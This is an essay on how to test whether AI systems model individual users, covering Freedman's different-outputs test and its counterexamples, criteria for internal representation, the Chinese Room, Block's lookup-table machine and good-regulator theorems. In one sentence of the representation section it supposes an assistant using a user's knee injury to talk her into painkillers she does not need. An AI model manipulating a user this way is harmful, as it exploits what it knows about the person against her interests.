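# Testing whether AI systems model individual humans: behavioural and internal criteria

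## What it means for an AI system to model an individual person

An AI system models an individual person when something inside it represents facts about that person and helps determine what the system does. For example, a chat assistant might represent that its user is new to chess, lives in Lisbon, or has a deadline on Friday. A system's user model is everything it represents about the person it is interacting with. An assistant that mistakes its user for a doctor when they are a nurse still has a user model, but part of that model is false.

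Suppose Ana and Ben use the same assistant, whose software stores old conversations and adds them to its input. Some weeks ago Ana mentioned that she had injured her knee, but Ben never mentioned an injury. Both now ask for a training plan for a 10 km run, and then for 17 × 23. If the assistant models Ana, one would expect her plan to go easier on the knee than Ben's. Both should get 391 for the multiplication because Ana's injury is irrelevant to it, and giving her the same answer as Ben does not mean the assistant has stopped modelling her.

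### The term "human-aware AI"

Researchers often discuss such systems under the label human-aware AI, which means, roughly, AI whose processing takes account of the people it deals with. *Human-Modeling in Sequential Decision-Making* (Tulli, Vasileiou and Sreedharan, 2024) traces the label's consistent use to a 2005 paper by Alami and colleagues on robots that plan tasks alongside people and have to infer what those people are trying to do. *AI-HRI Brings New Dimensions to Human-Aware Design for Human-Aware AI* (Freedman, 2022) dates the label too late, to the 2016 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI).

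The 2016 conference made the label prominent. IJCAI's call for papers announced human-aware AI as a "special theme" (Freedman calls it a track), with submissions through the main track. The call described the theme in one sentence, about the beneficial ways in which AI works together with people. The programme (IJCAI, *25th International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence*) had one invited panel and two paper sessions on the theme, all on the same day. The programme chair, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, returned to the subject in a February 2018 presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (Kambhampati, 2019) is the written version of the address, and most later work cites the *AI Magazine* version of the same text (Kambhampati, 2020).

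Kambhampati describes human-aware systems as goal-directed, autonomous systems that can interact, collaborate and team up with people effectively. In Kambhampati's sketch of how to build one, the machine needs its own model of the task, an estimate of the human's goals and abilities, and an estimate of what the human believes about the machine. In one example, a robot searches a disaster site for injured people while a human commander waits elsewhere with an outdated map. The robot finds debris on the shortest route. Because it estimates what the commander expects, it can clear the debris and take the expected route, or take another route and tell the commander the one fact that explains the detour. Both estimates count as part of a user model, since both are about the person.

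None of this amounts to a formal definition. Freedman went through the 2016 conference material, the 2018 talk and the 2020 article and found motivations and examples but no definition, and admits to having earlier offered a loose gloss, "AI that thinks about people". Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, likewise call the existing accounts of human-aware AI insufficient. The lack of a definition is probably due partly to genre, since conference themes and presidential addresses are meant to draw people to a subject, and a strict definition would have turned some of them away. There may also have been little need for one. Kambhampati's group mostly worked with explicit planning models, which list the conditions and effects of each action, so anyone who wonders whether such a robot has a model of the commander can check the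 program. Nobody writes the user model of a modern chat assistant by hand, so whether the assistant has one cannot be checked in the same way.

Related labels add to the confusion. Tulli and colleagues use "human-centred AI" for design that puts the user's experience first. Such design need not involve a detailed model of the user, so an app with large, legible buttons would qualify. "Human-compatible AI" refers to a set of problems, mainly about safety and ethics. "Human-in-the-loop AI" now mostly refers to machine learning in which people take part in the training.

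Tulli and colleagues also offer their own account, in which a system is human-aware if its designers acknowledged that people would interact with it and considered modelling those people. They add that a designer may consider an explicit model, decide against it, and still have built a human-aware system. This account works well for sorting papers, since most of the 46 they reviewed had no explicit representation of anyone's mental model and relied on fixed assumptions about people. It helps little in deciding whether the assistant models Ana, because the assistant could be human-aware while holding no information about her. A tester would also have to interview the designers to find out whether it was human-aware.

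### Functions, activations and representations

From outside, an assistant is a function, a rule that takes inputs and returns an output. Multiplication takes 17 and 23 and returns 391. A language model, the kind of program behind most chat assistants, takes a stretch of text and returns more text. Freedman writes a human-aware system as

f(x₁, …, xₖ, context(h), h)

where the x's are ordinary inputs such as the request, context(h) is relevant information about the person's situation and history, and h is the person.

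Although the notation treats a person as an input, no program can take a person as an input. The assistant can learn about Ana only through cues, which are the parts of its input that carry information about her, such as the sentence about her knee, her name and perhaps her style of writing. Without these cues, it could not distinguish her from Ben. Some cues are easy to overlook. For example, the names "Ana" and "Ben" hint at each user's sex, so if the assistant receives them, the knee is no longer the only difference between the two users' inputs.

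Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so Ben could ask twice and get two different plans. A strict test therefore compares how likely the assistant is to give each possible plan to Ana and to Ben. The tester must also decide which components count as part of the system. Freedman asks whether, in a robot with separate components for conversation, planning and movement, each component is human-aware or only the whole robot is. In Ana's case, the store of old conversations and the language model are separate pieces of software, and without the store the model has no access to the fact that Ana hurt her knee and Ben did not.

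A language model is a neural network that converts text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. These intermediate numbers are called activations. Anyone with full access to the model can record them, but they have no labels identifying a particular pattern as, say, "injured knee". To call a pattern of activations a representation is to claim that it stands for something, and philosophers and scientists disagree about what conditions it must meet to do so.

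*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts notions of representation into three levels. On the most permissive, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents how excited she is. A stricter notion requires that the information be useful for the system's goals, or be in a format that later stages could readily process. The signals leaving the retina, for instance, carry information about the identity of the object in view, but it needs much more processing before it can guide action. The strictest notion requires that the system use the state, meaning that the state causally affects what happens downstream.

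The permissive notion is too easy to satisfy to be useful here. Ana's input contains a sentence that Ben's lacks, and it would be surprising if the activations showed no trace of that difference. The notion also does not allow for misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues give the case of someone wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image. This person reaches left for things on the right, yet their internal state correlates with the scene as well as a normal viewer's does, so correlation alone gives no grounds for calling the representation wrong. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore combines three criteria that go back to Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023): the activations must correlate with the property, the model must use that information in its task, and misrepresentation must be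 possible.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, is more exact about what carrying information means. The measure is mutual information,

I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R|z)

where R is the internal state, z is the feature, H(R) is the average uncertainty about R, and H(R|z) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has learned z. The measure is symmetric, so one can start from z instead. Suppose that half of the assistant's users have a knee injury. The uncertainty about any one of them is then 1 bit. A pattern of activations that appears for 80% of the injured users and 20% of the others lowers it to about 0.72 bits, and so carries about 0.28 bits about injury. Anything above zero meets Yetman's information condition.

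Yetman sets three more conditions. First, the system must be able to adjust its behaviour to the state in a way that fits the state's content. A map of Toronto that is good only for soaking up spilled milk fails this condition. Second, this adjustment must enable behaviour that is related to the feature and survives small changes in circumstances. Third, the state must play a causal part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Yetman deliberately does not require the behaviour to succeed, because someone who holds the map the wrong way round will reliably get lost but still has a map. Similarly, an assistant that used Ana's injury to talk her into taking painkillers she did not need would still be modelling her. Kambhampati warns that mental models make manipulation possible.

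### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary for something if nothing qualifies without it, and sufficient if everything that meets it qualifies. Being an adult is necessary for voting in most national elections, but not sufficient, since a voter normally needs citizenship too. A single case that meets the condition but does not qualify refutes a claim of sufficiency, and a single case that qualifies without meeting the condition refutes a claim of necessity.

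Passing a test based on a sufficient condition establishes the claim being tested, but only failing a test based on a necessary condition refutes it. Yetman presents the four conditions as jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary, so a state that fails one of them might still be a representation.

A behavioural criterion is one that a tester can check from inputs and outputs alone, while an internal criterion refers to the representations or processing behind the output. The best-known behavioural criterion for human-aware AI is the different-outputs test, which requires a system to give different outputs to at least two people when all other inputs are the same. Freedman stated the test formally to argue that passing it is neither sufficient nor necessary for a system to be human-aware.

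### Four claims that are easy to run together

"The assistant models Ana" can mean at least four things. The weakest is *dependence*, which means that the assistant's output depends on who is asking, so that Ana's plan differs from Ben's because of some cue about her. *Information* means that the assistant's internal state carries something about her, such as her injury. This can be true without dependence. When Ana asks for 17 × 23, the assistant's activations may still carry information about her knee injury, even though the answer is 391 for anyone who asks.

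*Use* is the claim that this information helps to produce the output. Behavioural tests can show this without examining the network's internals. If Ana's plan reliably changes when a tester deletes only the sentence about her knee, information from that sentence must have passed through the network and affected the result. But the test doesn't show what the network derived from the sentence. It may have represented something like "this runner has an injured knee", which would also shape its advice on stairs or shoes. Or the word "knee" may simply have triggered a stock warning about running on hard ground.

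The last claim, *individuality*, is that the information concerns this person and not only a group to which she belongs. Much of the published work does not show this. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) presents TalkTuner, a prototype that shows users how a chatbot is modelling them, with a percentage for its confidence. The display covers age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. All four are facts about the user, but she shares each with millions of others, and a system that held nothing else would treat all users with the same four values alike.

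The line between modelling a person and modelling a group is not sharp, since people with knee injuries are a group too. It seems best to ask where the information came from and how finely it separates people. An assistant that goes easy on Ana because she told it about her knee injury is responding to her. If it goes easy on her because runners of her age often have bad knees, it will go easy on every runner of that age, including those with healthy knees.

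No single test covers all four claims. For example, a probe, which is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the user from activations, addresses only the claim about information. Even then, the probe's accuracy needs to be compared with how well the text alone predicts that property. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that wording alone predicts TalkTuner's four attributes almost as well as the published probes do.

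| Test | Claim it can bear on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the outputs that two people receive | Dependence, if chance and other differences in the input are ruled out | What the system holds about either person |
| Change one cue and keep the rest of the input fixed | Dependence, and in a thin sense information and use | Whether the system represents the fact or reacts to a word |
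| Compare with a group baseline, the score reachable from a person's demographic group or the average person alone | Individuality | How the system arrives at its answers |
| Ask the system what it holds about the user | Information, if the answer is right and hard to guess | Whether the same information shapes other answers |
| Train a probe on the activations | Information | Use |
| Intervene, that is, change the activations deliberately and see whether the output changes as predicted | Use | Individuality, unless the altered fact is specific to the person |

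## The test of whether outputs differ between people, and its counterexamples

Freedman stated the different-outputs test formally in 2022, in a short paper for a symposium on AI and human-robot interaction. He wrote the paper mostly to raise questions for other researchers. One of them is whether human awareness could have a standard test, as machine conversation has the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. He expects that any such test would be more complicated than a checklist, and gives one simple condition to show why:

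∃ h₁, h₂ ∈ H : f(x₁, …, xₖ, context(h₁), h₁) ≠ f(x₁, …, xₖ, context(h₂), h₂)

The test requires f to give different outputs for at least two people, h₁ and h₂, when the ordinary inputs x₁ to xₖ are the same for both. The symbol ∃ means "there exist", and H is the set of all humans. A person's context includes their point of view and the things around them.

The condition is based on the idea that a human-aware system can think about people as individuals and so will not respond to everyone in the same way. Freedman calls this an "oversimplified belief" and refutes it in the same paragraph. The belief is still natural, and roughly the same one leads us to expect Ana's training plan to put less strain on the knee than Ben's.

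The condition is very weak because a system meets it if its outputs differ between any two of the world's eight billion people. A tester can confirm it with a single pair but can refute it only by checking everyone. If outputs differ within 1% of pairs, a tester who tries 100 random pairs has a 37% chance of seeing no difference (0.99¹⁰⁰), and needs 299 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one.

The context also changes along with the person. A weather service that reads a phone's location passes the test because it gives Ana the forecast for Lisbon and Ben the forecast for Oslo. If they swapped cities, they would swap forecasts, so the service responds to the phone's location, not to who is holding it.

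### Systems that pass without modelling anyone

Freedman's counterexample to sufficiency is a random number generator. It ignores all its inputs, including the person, but has what he calls a "decent probability" of giving two people different numbers. The probability is easy to work out. Let the generator pick one of n equally likely numbers for each of N people. Whatever number the first person gets, each of the other N − 1 people gets the same one with probability 1/n, so all of them match with probability (1/n)^(N−1). The chance that at least two outputs differ is therefore

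1 − n^−(N−1)

With ten possible numbers, this probability is 0.9 for two people and 0.9999 for five. Even a coin toss, where n is 2, gives 0.94 for five people. Since H contains every human, the generator is practically certain to pass, so "decent probability" is an understatement.

Chat assistants are somewhat like the generator. They usually choose their words partly at random, and their answers can vary even with that randomness switched off, according to Suiche's *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*. Suiche reports that researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent a large language model the same request 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs. At least 15% of the pairs among those 1,000 outputs must have differed, however often each of the 80 came up. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, quoted by Willison (2025), attributes the variation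 mainly to servers processing requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the servers are. Ana and Ben could therefore get different plans because Ben asked at a busier hour.

The random generator fails a test that compares probabilities instead of single outputs, because everyone has the same one-in-ten chance of getting each number. The generator is therefore a counterexample to the formula as written, but not to that version of the test.

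Refuting that version too requires a deterministic system, which always gives the same output for the same input. One example is a program that has a single training plan and prints the user's name at the top. Ana's copy always begins with "Ana" and Ben's with "Ben", so the program passes, although it would give Ana the same exercises whether or not she had hurt her knee.

One could object that this program has a user model with one entry, the user's name, which it does use. That seems fair, but it means that passing the test can establish almost nothing. The objection is weaker against a program that gives one training plan to users with even account numbers and another to users with odd ones. Companies often split users in a similar way to compare two versions of a product. The two plans could differ greatly, and each user would always get the same one, but the difference would have nothing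 to do with the runners.

Many real systems fall between the account-number program and an assistant that models Ana. Freedman discusses recommender systems that match a person's recent choices with those of other people. Their suggestions differ between users because the users have made different choices. He objects that such a system does not consider why the person made those choices. If Ana buys a cookery book as a present for her father, she may see cookery books for weeks. Freedman does not say whether the recommender is human-aware, but it would easily pass the different-outputs test.

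### A system that models people and gives them all the same answer

The counterexample to necessity is an algorithm that uses a lot of computing power to think about each person when answering a hard question. Freedman's example of such a question is whether to violate Asimov's Laws, the rules in Isaac Asimov's fiction that, among other things, forbid robots to harm humans. However long the algorithm thinks about a person, it finds no reason to change its answer, so everybody gets the same refusal. This system fails the condition, yet Freedman considers it "likely human-aware".

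He is right to hedge, because the description fits systems that work in different ways. One such system is a robot that has refused to harm anyone so far, but would agree to cut off a trapped person's leg if nothing else could save their life. Its answer would change for some possible person in some possible situation, though perhaps for nobody alive today. This is the best case for Freedman's argument, because what the robot finds out about each person could have changed its answer, much as a doctor who examines forty healthy patients and sends them all home has still examined each of them. However, the robot is a counterexample only if H is limited to actual people in their actual situations. If h₁ and h₂ can also be people who might have existed, or people in situations that might have arisen, the robot passes the test.

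If a system would give the same answer for every possible person, its deliberation about a person may have no effect on the answer. For example, a program might compile a long file about Ana, delete it, and print a refusal that a programmer wrote in advance. The file plays no part in producing the refusal. Under the strictest notion of representation that Baker and colleagues distinguish, a state represents something only if the system uses it, so nothing in the file represents Ana. It would be odd to call this program human-aware merely because it processed information about her.

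But deliberation can also produce an answer that never varies. For example, a program might take a whole number n, compute n² + n, and report whether the result is odd. It always reports "no", because n² + n equals n(n + 1), the product of two consecutive whole numbers, one of which must be even. The program still works out its answer each time. Given 3, it computes 12, and an engineer who changed that 12 to 13 in the program's memory would get "yes".

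A robot could be built on the same plan. It would use the facts about each person to work out whether an exception to its rule applied, even though the exceptions were worded so that no possible person could meet them. The robot would compute its answer from information about Ana, but she would be no worse off if it had none. Whether it counts as human-aware depends on what the term is for. A researcher studying how the robot works would have reason to call it human-aware, while a user who wants to know whether it will ever take her circumstances into account would have reason not to.

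The counterexample therefore works against the formula as written, but is much weaker against a version that covers possible people. On the design-based account of Tulli and colleagues, it is easier to show that a system can be human-aware without passing the test, since a system with one evacuation announcement for a whole building could count as human-aware. But this system has no information about anyone, so it is not an example of a system that models Ana but fails the test.

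### Stronger and weaker versions of the test

An obvious fix is to require that outputs differ between most or all pairs of people. The table shows each version applied to the world's population, with one fixed request.

| System | Some pair differs | Most pairs differ | Every pair differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints one random digit | Almost certainly | Yes, about 90% | No |
| Prints 24 random digits | Almost certainly | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |
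| Prints one plan with the user's name on it | Yes | Yes | No, since people share names |
| Chooses between two plans by odd or even account number | Yes | About half | No |
| Prints the user's account number | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Models each runner, and receives a request for a plan | Yes | Probably | No, since some runners need the same plan |
| Models each runner, and receives 17 × 23 | No | No | No |
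| Deliberates about each person and always refuses | No | No | No |

Requiring outputs to differ for more pairs of people does not fix the test. A system that models people but gives them all the same output would still fail. Good assistants would also fail the strictest version, which requires different plans even for two runners with the same injury, goal and history. Systems that model nobody could still pass. A generator that prints 24 random digits has a better than 99.99% chance of giving each of eight billion people a different output, and a program that prints each person's account number is certain to do so.

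Another approach is to measure how often outputs differ. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) uses a condition of the same logical form as Freedman's to look for discrimination. It calls software causally fair with respect to a characteristic, such as race, if changing only that characteristic never changes the output. One pair of loan applicants who differ only in race and get different decisions is enough to show that the software is not causally fair, just as one pair of people is enough to satisfy Freedman's condition.

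Galhotra and colleagues measure the extent of discrimination with a causal discrimination score, the fraction of inputs for which some change to the chosen characteristics changes the output. In their example of sentencing software, a score of 13% for race would mean that changing only a person's race affects the recommendation in 13% of possible cases. Their tool, Themis, estimates the score from random inputs. With 1,000 inputs and a score of 13%, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points at 95% confidence.

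If the whole person is what varies, the score for a single request is either 0 or 100%, because once any two people get different outputs, everyone has a counterpart whose output differs from their own. The score over many requests is then the share of requests whose answer depends on who is asking. Freedman's formula leaves open which requests count, so an assistant that models Ana fails on 17 × 23 and passes on the training plan. If a difference on any request is enough, the assistant passes overall, which resolves the multiplication counterexample. The robot that always refuses could also pass, provided that it also handles requests on which people's circumstances make a difference.

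Galhotra and colleagues also prove that the score never falls when more characteristics vary at once. For example, a program that reacts only to names will still react when name, age and occupation vary together. Freedman's condition is the easiest version to pass because it varies everything about the person at once, and a reaction to any cue is enough.

The sign ≠ also needs care, because two plans that differ only by a comma are different outputs. Galhotra and colleagues allow for a distance between outputs, from 0 to 1, with a threshold below which a difference does not count. A sensible threshold would exclude a difference in the name at the top of a long plan, but not the program that bases its plans on account numbers, since those plans could be as far apart as any two plans for Ana and Ben. The problem with that program is the reason its outputs differ, which none of these versions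 of the test takes into account.

### Processing, scores and hidden operators

Freedman takes the counterexamples as evidence that what happens inside f matters as much as its inputs and outputs, and as support for interpretable models and methods of explanation. He thinks the Turing test does not need to examine a system's internals, because the judge is evaluating the behaviour itself. He compares the question of whether a program that merely reproduces a human-aware system's responses would be human-aware to the one in John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about answering in Chinese without understanding it.

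These counterexamples do not establish Freedman's conclusion on their own, because they refute only one weak behavioural condition. A better behavioural test might exclude the generator and the account-number program without examining their internals. The program that deletes its file on Ana and the robot whose exceptions nobody can meet provide a stronger argument. Both give every possible person the same refusal, so comparing their answers could not distinguish them, although only the robot computes its answer from facts about Ana.

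Freedman also doubts that a single number could convey how human-aware a system is. He asks whether people could tell from an accuracy percentage how well a robot can think about them, and points to evidence that most people reason qualitatively, within particular domains. Questionnaires have problems too, since Likert items, on which people rate how far they agree with a statement, need careful analysis, and the answers come only from people with access to such studies. He would like a middle ground in which objective and subjective evaluations correlate, but does not say what it would look like.

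The discrimination score gives some support to these doubts. When the test swaps one whole person for another, a program that puts the user's name on every output would score 100%, while an assistant that used Ana's injury only where it was relevant would score much lower. The score is useful as a measure of how many requests have answers that depend on who is asking, but it would be misleading as a grade for human awareness.

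Freedman's most concrete proposal is about testing during development. AI researchers often finish a system before they try it on people, whereas researchers in human-robot interaction often begin with Wizard-of-Oz studies, in which a participant interacts with a robot that a hidden person operates. Researchers can learn from the participant what people expect of the robot, and from the operator what a human would do in its place. Freedman suggests using the operator's responses as a benchmark for each component of the AI system. When a component seems ready, it takes over part of the operator's job in a further study, where it informs, guides or instructs the operator, who still controls the robot. He calls these "cyborg" Wizard-of-Oz studies, after cyborg chess, in which people play with a machine's help.

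The benchmark clearly improves on the different-outputs test by supplying an expected response for each participant. If there are ten possible responses, a random generator will match the operator one time in ten, and will match in five situations in a row only once in 100,000 times. But the benchmark still compares only outputs, and a component could match the operator by relying on the same stereotypes. Freedman describes the method as preliminary and reports no trial of it. Tulli and colleagues also favour studies with human participants, but to find out whether a human-aware system is effective, which they treat as separate from whether it is human-aware.

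The cyborg studies also raise ethical problems. A component might mistakenly tell the operator to do something harmful. If the researchers had told the operator to follow its instructions, the study would resemble Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants gave another person what they believed were electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Letting the operator refuse avoids this problem, but the robot's behaviour may then no longer reflect the component's advice. Freedman asks whether this would spoil the assessment, and thinks the answer may depend on whether the component supplies information or makes decisions. Researchers can check a report that a participant looks tired even if the operator ignores it. But if the component decides to end the session and the operator carries on, they can't observe how the participant would have reacted to stopping.

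## Arguments for and against looking inside the system

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether behaviour alone can establish that something thinks, understands or believes. Freedman cited the Chinese Room, an argument from that debate, in support of examining a system's processing. The debate helps in deciding how to test for a user model, but its best-known arguments are about understanding and intelligence, and a system may need neither to model Ana.

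### The Chinese Room

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) argued against the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. His main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out of the restaurant without paying. A reader would infer, without being told, that he didn't eat it, and Schank's program could also answer questions that required this kind of inference.

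Searle imagines doing the program's work himself. He sits in a locked room with several batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English. The rules specify which symbols to hand out in response to which others, and he recognises the symbols by shape alone. The people outside call one batch a story, another the questions, and the symbols he hands out the answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he does not understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the program has nothing he lacks, so he concludes it does not understand the stories either.

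One common reply is that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rules and his scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. This answer assumes that if a person doesn't understand something, nothing inside that person can understand it either, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

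Searle's argument rules out too much to help a tester. He claims that no program is sufficient for understanding, because a person could follow any program without understanding anything. He denies that his point is merely that machines can give the same output while working on different principles. If he is right, every program fails, so a tester gains nothing by examining one. The argument therefore counts against an internal criterion based on computation as much as against a behavioural one.

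But the room could model a person even if nothing in it understood her. Suppose Ana sends in a note in Chinese saying that she has hurt her knee. The rules tell the man to draw a circle on his scratch paper whenever those symbols arrive. When a second note asks for a training plan, he must use one page of rules if there is a circle and a different page if there isn't. The man doesn't know what either note means. Still, the circle carries information about Ana, affects the plan she receives, and would be wrong if she had been joking.

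### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) argues for an internal criterion. He defends what he calls psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. Under this doctrine, two systems could respond identically to every actual and possible input even though one is fully intelligent and the other not at all.

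Block begins by making the behavioural view as strong as he can. If intelligence were defined as passing the Turing test, it would make no sense to ask whether a machine had passed by luck, so he defines it as a disposition to pass. He then removes the judge, who might reject an intelligent machine for its mechanical style or accept a mindless one. For example, Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist with about 200 lines of code that reacted to key words, and his secretary asked him to leave the room before talking to it. The resulting criterion is a disposition to give sensible replies to any sequence of messages, "whatever they may be". It therefore covers messages that nobody sends, much as a stricter different-outputs test would cover people who do not exist.

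Much depends here on what "sensible" means. Block doubts that anyone could define it without presupposing intelligence, but grants a definition for the sake of argument. A tester can't simply assume one. For *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) asked 117 people to judge items from nine published tests of commonsense and social reasoning. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Agreeing on the right training plan for Ana is unlikely to be easier.

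Block thinks the behavioural view fails even with a perfect definition. His counterexample is a machine whose programmers have written out a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some length. The machine answers as an intelligent person would, whatever the judge types, but all it does is find the conversation so far in its list and print the reply next to it.

The same design works for an assistant. Suppose Ana can send any of 100 messages at each turn, for 10 turns. A table of replies for her needs 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, entries for the last turn alone, one for each possible sequence of ten messages. The replies allow for her injured knee exactly as a careful coach's would, so nothing she could type in ten turns would distinguish this assistant from one that keeps track of her. Whoever wrote the table must have thought about Ana, but the machine that searches it does not seem to model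 her at all.

If the assistant's only information about people comes from their messages, one table can serve everybody, because two people who send the same messages will get the same replies. Ana needs her own table only if the assistant starts with a file on her. A file of 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million possible versions (2²⁰), so covering them all would take roughly 10²⁶ entries in total.

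Block uses the lookup machine to show that some kinds of processing are not good enough for intelligence, which leaves room for many that are. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and behave just as we do. Psychologists then discover that the Martians' minds work on quite different principles from ours. Block says that denying their intelligence would be "crude human chauvinism". An internal criterion for user models likewise shouldn't prescribe a format. An assistant might store Ana's injury as a sentence, a single number or a pattern across thousands of activations.

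Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. He compares it to a man who courts a woman by reciting romantic lines that someone whispers to him. Reciting does differ from speaking for oneself, but the woman hears the same words either way. The difference counts as behaviour only in a broad sense that includes where the words came from, which a tester who sees only inputs and outputs can't observe.

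### Whether it matters that nobody could build the table

An obvious reply is that no real system works like this. At 100 bytes per reply, the table for Ana would fill ten billion one-terabyte drives, and a program that wrote a billion replies a second would take about 3,200 years to finish it. A choice of 100 messages is also unrealistically small, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words yields 10²⁰ five-word strings.

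A language model with a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, occupies two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. That is enough to store one in every five billion of the table's entries. If the model replies well to messages that a tester picks at random from the whole range, it must be computing its replies from something far smaller than the table. Ana's knee matters in a huge number of those conversations. The compact way to handle them all is to record the injury once and consult that record whenever it is relevant, which is more or less what having a user model means.

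I think this is a good argument, but not a proof. It works only if the test cases are hard to predict, because a system could pass a published test of 500 questions with a table of 500 answers, which fits in 50 kilobytes. The argument also doesn't show what the system has compressed. A system could get many cases right without a user model by giving a stock warning about knees or using general knowledge about runners. The tester therefore needs cases where these shortcuts and a user model would lead to different replies.

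Block could accept all of this. He was asking what intelligence is, and a machine that nobody could build can still be a counterexample to a definition. A tester wants to know what to conclude about a real assistant. The lookup machine shows that good behaviour does not guarantee a user model, but it is no reason to dismiss good behaviour as evidence of one.

### The case for better behavioural tests

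Block notes that Turing offered only a sufficient condition for intelligence, so a machine that failed his test might still be intelligent. Block gives the example of a machine whose program makes it believe that acting intelligently is against its interests. Similarly, an assistant may represent Ana's injury accurately but never show this in its answers if the company running it has instructed it not to personalise them.

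Block shows how a behaviourist could handle such cases by replacing "disposition" with "capacity". A disposition is defined by what a system does given an input, and a capacity by what it does given an input and certain internal states, such as the right motivation. An assistant told not to personalise would still have the capacity to adapt Ana's plan. However, this change makes internal states part of the criterion again. A tester may be able to restore the behaviour by removing the instruction, but if training had suppressed the behaviour, the tester would have to find out what inside the network was preventing it.

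Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, think the usual problem is testing too little behaviour. They describe two shopping agents that are equally good at getting users to buy what they recommend. One recommends highly rated products regardless of what the user likes, and the other works out the user's preferences. Sales figures cannot distinguish the two agents, but a tester could do so by changing the ratings while keeping the user the same, because only the first agent's recommendations would follow the ratings.

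They state the idea formally. Let π be a policy, a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation, let M(π) be its score, and let φ(π) be the property of interest, such as whether it relies on the user's preferences. The score does not identify the property if two policies have the same M but different φ. A behavioural test B, which the tester computes from the agent's actions, must then satisfy

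φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B) ⇒ B(π_A) ≠ B(π_B)

so that any two policies that differ in the property get different test results.

This is more demanding than the different-outputs test, because the tester has to say in advance which property matters and vary the situation accordingly. Cherep and colleagues also describe a comparison of walking robots in which simple repeating rhythms, without sensor input, competed well with learned controllers on standard tests. When the sensors became noisy, the rhythms kept working but the learned controllers got much worse. A controller could therefore score well on the standard tests without any information about its surroundings, and only the noise revealed which controllers were using such information.

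In the formula, B depends only on actions, so two systems that act alike in every possible situation get the same result. Such a test can therefore detect only properties that behaviour determines, such as recommending products by their ratings. It cannot detect whether a system computes an invariable refusal from facts about Ana, as the robot with exceptions that nobody can meet does. Cherep and colleagues do not claim that it can. They regard research on internal mechanisms as complementary, with behavioural tests finding a pattern and internal analysis explaining how the system produces it.

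The vision scientist David Marr distinguished between the problem a system solves, the representations and procedures it uses to solve it, and the hardware that runs them. Ying and colleagues use this scheme to sort claims about human-likeness, and it also helps to clarify the disagreement about looking inside the system. Whether Ana's plan depends on who is asking is a question at the first level. Whether the assistant represents her injury is a question at the second, where behaviour is evidence but not conclusive.

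### From competence to an internal model

Some researchers have tried to close this gap by proving mathematically that any sufficiently successful system must contain a model. If such a proof covered assistants and their users, a tester could establish that an assistant models Ana by showing that it serves her well.

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, made the best-known attempt. A regulator acts on a system to keep the outcomes steady, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. They measured its success by the entropy of the outcomes,

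H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs and higher when outcomes vary.

Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same state of the system with different actions, and these lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability from one action to the other would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and so lower its entropy, which means the regulator was not optimal. In an optimal regulator, all the actions taken in a given state lead to the same outcome, so all but one can be removed. This leaves a rule that assigns one action to each state, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system.

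That is a weak sense of "model". Conant and Ashby concede that a needlessly complicated regulator could do equally well without being a model. More seriously, Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that the rule may assign the same action to every state. If one gentle plan gets every runner to 10 km without injury, an assistant that sends it to everyone is an optimal regulator, even though its "model" of Ana uses no information about her. The measure of success is also odd, because if a plan injured every runner in the same way, the outcomes would still have zero entropy.

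Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a more general result by changing what it means to have a model. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose "intentional stance" consists in treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals and using these to predict what it will do. Their regulator has internal states x, and its environment has states y. A set R contains pairs (x, y) from which the two together never leave the acceptable range. An observer can then attribute to the regulator, in state x, the belief that the environment is in one of the states

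ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ R}

These beliefs provably change consistently. After each action and sensor reading, the new set still includes every state a careful reasoner could not yet rule out.

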